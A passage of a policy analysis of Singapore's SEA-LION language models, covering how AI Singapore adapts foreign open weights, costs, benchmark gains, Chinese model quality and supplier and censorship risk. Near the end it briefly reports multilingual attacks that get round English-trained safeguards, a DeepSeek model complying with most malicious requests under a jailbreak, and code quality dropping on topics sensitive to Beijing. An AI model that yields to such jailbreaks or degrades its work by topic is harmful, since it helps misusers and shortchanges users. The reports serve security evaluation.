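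Training the larger model took 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips 26 days on Amazon's cloud. By the usual formula, that was

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 980 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

or about a 160th of what Apertus 70B needed. The results were mixed. Computer Weekly reports that the model beat GPT-4 at recognising sentiment on a South-East Asian test suite and came second to it in reasoning. In English it was very weak. AI Singapore reported a score of 26.9 per cent on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where guessing among the four answers would earn 25.

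Since version 2, in 2024, the team has built its models on other developers' weights. It used Llama 3 for version 2, then Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 for version 3. For version 4, in late 2025, it adapted several models in parallel, including Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Version 4.5, released in May 2026, used a newer Qwen model, and version 4.8, in September, used Nvidia's Nemotron 3. *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, in the model directory LLM Reference, lists a version 5 from November, but it also dates the 2023 models to September 2024, so the version 5 entry needs confirmation.

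The Qwen release attracted most of the attention. Singapore stopped using Meta's models but kept Google's, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the release as a change of supplier. The project's download page, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, offers versions built on Gemma, Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. AI Singapore has spread its dependence across suppliers in the United States, China and Switzerland, which it couldn't do with a single national model.

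### What the adaptation adds

The team usually resumes a model's main training on new text, mostly in regional languages (continued pre-training), then fine-tunes it to follow instructions in those languages. *OpenSeal* (2026), by researchers outside the project, puts the extra text for version 4 at about 500 billion tokens for the Gemma model and 100 billion for Qwen. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the extra text for Qwen was about 0.3 per cent of the original amount. That is far below the one-third threshold above which the EU would treat AI Singapore as the provider of a new model.

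The team measures the effect with SEA-HELM, a collection of tests in the region's languages. Native speakers help write the tests, and the results are averaged by language after subtracting the score expected from random guessing. The table gives scores out of 100 for instruction-following models before and after adaptation.

| Adapted model | Starting weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
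| Version 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 41.5 | 61.8 |
| Version 3, 9 billion | Gemma 2 (Google) | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| Version 4.8, 30 billion | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 46.9 | 51.6 |
| Version 4.8, 120 billion | Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Scores are comparable only within each row, because the team broadened the tests and went from four languages to seven between the two versions. SEA-HELM also comes from the same group as the SEA-LION models, with several people working on both, and a team tends to improve at what it chooses to measure.

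Even so, the gains are large for the money. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports that continued pre-training of the Gemma model for version 3 took about ten days on 64 H100 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, that is about $31,000, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The model also improved in English, because the team kept a quarter of the new text in English to stop it forgetting what it knew.

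The choice of starting weights mattered almost as much as the adaptation. Unmodified Gemma 2 scored 55, while Sailor2, which other researchers had built for South-East Asia, scored 43. A public team that downloads the best available model therefore starts well ahead of one with a worse model and good regional data. Ng and colleagues also found that continued pre-training alone added only six or seven points, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also relied on foreign models, as Gemma and Qwen generated 5 million of the 7.3 million question-and-answer pairs in the main regional stage.

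*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) shows more clearly which languages benefit. The 120-billion-parameter model's score rose from 22 to 56 in Tamil and from 5 to 31 in Burmese, which together account for three-fifths of the average gain. Its score in Indonesian, which Nvidia already covered well, rose by only two points. The adaptation took roughly 8,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, which would cost about $26,000 at three dollars an hour.

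The smaller model's gains were limited. The team's summary compares it with a newer Nvidia model that scored 46.1, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it was over the weights the team started from. Compared with those starting weights, its Thai score fell slightly and its Indonesian score barely changed. On cultural questions in Burmese, it scored zero both before and after the team's training.

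Part of the trouble is how the tokenizer splits text. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the trained network. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as the one AI Singapore used before. The same document therefore takes up about five times as much of the model's working memory, and the model learns less from extra training data. A developer that trains from scratch can choose its own tokenizer, as AI Singapore did in 2023.

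### Would a new model have been better?

Singapore could have afforded to train a much larger model of its own. A company would have paid about $12 million for the main Apertus 70B training run, less than a quarter of the Singaporean programme's budget. But the result would probably have been worse than a model built on foreign open weights. Although the Swiss designed Apertus for many languages, Qwen2.5, a free Chinese model, clearly beat it on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge.

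This is strong evidence for the objection where the aim is good performance in neglected languages. It is not conclusive for a government that wants to know what data the model was trained on. AI Singapore rejected Llama 2 because its data was undisclosed, but the data for Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen wasn't fully disclosed either. By adopting them, the team gave up the copyright assurance that had been its main reason for training from scratch. Nvidia publishes much more of the data for Nemotron, and the version built on Apertus has a fully open base. Singapore has the Apertus option only because Switzerland paid to train that model from scratch.

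Licences can also restrict a government that adapts foreign weights. Ng and colleagues announced SEA-LION version 3 under the permissive MIT licence, but the conditions Meta and Google attached to its base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, still apply. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the Chinese model was the safer choice on licensing.

### The Chinese models: quality and use

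The case for adapting free weights increasingly depends on Chinese companies, which published the strongest ones in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of these models. According to National Law Review, in May CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6. The article describes Opus 4.6 as about six months older than GLM-5.2, but the two were released only about four months apart, so the lag depends partly on whether one counts from a model's release or from the date of the test.

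Epoch AI instead uses its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch measures the lag as the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. At the start of 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. The figure includes closed Chinese models, so it may understate the lag for a government that can use only published weights.

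Open models generally lag the best closed ones by about half a year, but a single test can suggest a much smaller or larger gap. In July, Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In government hacking tests the same month, it was far behind the best closed models. The general lag hardly matters for translating a ministry's letters, but it matters more for a government that needs help finding flaws in its own software.

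Adoption figures also need care, because each counts something different:

- **Tokens on OpenRouter.** Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text on this service, which passes developers' requests on to many models. The figure leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, and anyone running a model on their own machines. One automated coding job can also use as many tokens as thousands of short conversations.
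- **Downloads.** Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so this is not a count of users.
- **Derivatives.** Qwen is the base of about 40 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face. This is the best measure of influence on other developers, though it counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a national model.

Together the figures show that developers who choose open weights now often choose Chinese ones, but not that most of the world's AI use runs on them. SEA-LION's numbers are far smaller. Hugging Face's monthly counts in mid-2026 showed about 7,600 downloads for the version 4 models combined, although a single download can serve a whole company.

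### What a downloaded copy protects

A ministry that has downloaded Qwen-SEA-LION can keep using it whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government does. The model runs without a connection to its developer, so prompts stay private and nobody can switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. It also needs little equipment. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists a memory requirement of 51 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 GPU. Dell Technologies (2026) describes a transcription tool that uses SEA-LION on a laptop with no internet connection.

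The copy does not come with new versions. The frontier score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a copy of the best model in the world would be 14 points behind after a year. An open-weight copy usually starts behind. If its lag is seven months on the day of the download, the gap after t years is

14 × (7/12 + t)

which is about 8 points at first, 22 after one year and 36 after two. A government that replaces its copy every year stays between 8 and 22 points behind, as long as somebody keeps publishing replacements.

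The old copy doesn't get worse. If it translated court documents well in 2026, it will still do so in 2028, and local fine-tuning can teach it new laws and vocabulary. Ageing matters most where a model must compete with newer ones, as in cyber defence, or where staff can see that the free assistant on their phone is better than the one at work.

A government that has a model's weights also cannot tell what the model learned from training data the government has not seen. AI Singapore warns that version 4.5 has had no safety alignment and that it did not test the model against hostile prompts. It trained that version to imitate a larger Qwen model, and this would also pass on any bias in the larger model. According to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, attackers often get round safeguards learned in English by asking in another language,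 so AI Singapore built SEA-Guard, a separate filter that offers some protection by recognising harmful requests from a South-East Asian perspective.

### Supplier risk from Beijing

China could cut off future weights much as the United States cut off Anthropic's models. Since 2020, its catalogue of restricted technology exports has covered some AI techniques, including speech recognition and personalised content recommendation. It is unclear whether the catalogue covers language model weights. Any restrictions Beijing may be considering had not stopped Chinese companies from publishing very large models as of autumn 2026. The government can also pressure a company such as Alibaba without issuing a public rule.

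Commercial decisions are at least as likely to end the supply of open weights. Companies publish weights to attract developers, and may stop once they have enough paying customers. Alibaba already sold its largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-Max, only as an online service, while it published the weights of the smaller ones.

Censorship is a more immediate problem. Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train models to comply. Some of this censorship is in the weights, so running the model in Singapore doesn't remove it. Further training can reduce it, as the American company Perplexity tried to do in 2025 with its own version of DeepSeek's R1, but may leave some in place. None of SEA-HELM's eight categories specifically measures political bias.

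Security findings are harder to interpret. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code more often when the request mentioned a topic sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Both organisations are American, and CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. The results are for DeepSeek's 2025 models and may not apply to Qwen.

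Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan barred the company's products from government systems soon afterwards. Most restrictions on Chinese AI target services that send data to China, which a locally run copy of a model does not do. But officials don't always make that distinction, and a bank or defence contractor may refuse anything of Chinese origin to be safe. National Law Review warns that a national model inherits the legal risks of its base model.

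Singapore has responded by offering the same regional adaptation on several base models, so a customer that can't use Qwen can take the Gemma or Nemotron version. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the police and other security services, has also worked with the French company Mistral on a separate family of models called Phoenix. These reflect local law and Singapore's approach to issues such as drugs and race, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub*. Maintaining several models costs more than maintaining one, and the approach would fail if American, Chinese and French companies all stopped publishing open weights at once. That seems unlikely, though the choice could become much narrower.

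### Does adaptation build skills and bargaining power?

Teo argues that the people are worth more than the model. In *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它* (何, 2026), an article from Taiwan's *Business Weekly*, he says that his team could build a model from scratch if the worst happened. He adds that suppliers know this, and know that Singapore would walk away if they charged too much. He also believes that SEA-HELM will push every developer to improve in the region's languages, because they will compete on its public leaderboard.

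There is decent evidence that the developers are skilled. For version 4.8, they built a training system in which about 3,000 automated agents worked at once, attempting tasks with the current model while a stronger model marked their answers. They also moved the same regional training recipe from Alibaba's weights to Nvidia's within four months. About 25 of the 31 people who signed the 2025 paper were still on the team list for version 4.5 a year later, which is good retention in a field where private companies pay far more.

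But the team's skill is mostly in adapting existing models. Its one published attempt to train a model from scratch had 7 billion parameters and scored close to chance on English general knowledge. Training from scratch also involves choosing an architecture, collecting trillions of tokens and keeping thousands of chips running for months, and AI Singapore has less of a record in these tasks than the Swiss or Korean teams. In the worst case that Teo describes, it would have to rely on its oldest experience.

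Singapore has bargaining power, but it is hard to credit this to the team's skill alone. Google provided infrastructure and research help for the Gemma version, and Alibaba's engineers gave technical support for the Qwen one. Alibaba Cloud then advertised the result in *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). Large companies want a respected government as a reference customer in a market of nearly 700 million people. Singapore can bargain with competing suppliers mainly because several of them give away good models. It has published no figures on what it saved. Since the weights were free, any savings would have to be on cloud services, chips and support.

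The SEA-HELM leaderboard has had less effect on suppliers than Teo hopes. It had been public for well over a year when Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 5 in Burmese and 22 in Tamil. The later Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did worse in Tamil than the smaller Nemotron 3 model, scoring 17 against 23. Nvidia's models improved in the region's languages only when AI Singapore worked on them. That arrangement may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that developers are competing to serve the region.

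Version 4.8 also relies on Nvidia at nearly every layer. Nvidia made the chips, the starting weights, the training software and the model that marked the answers. AI Singapore can change the starting weights in its next release, but changing the chips would be harder.

Use of SEA-LION is growing from a low base. The Indonesian technology group GoTo has adopted it, a Thai research institute fine-tuned it for Thai, and more than 200 teams registered for a regional contest to build applications with language models. In January 2026 the government committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research up to 2030 (Yong, *Singapore to invest over $779 million in public AI research through 2030*). Part of that money could make Teo's fallback credible. Training a model the size of the smaller Apertus on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 580,000 H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation,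 which would cost about $1.2 million at $2 an hour. Doing this every two or three years would maintain the team's ability to train models and let it build a tokenizer for Khmer and Tamil that it could not get from a supplier.
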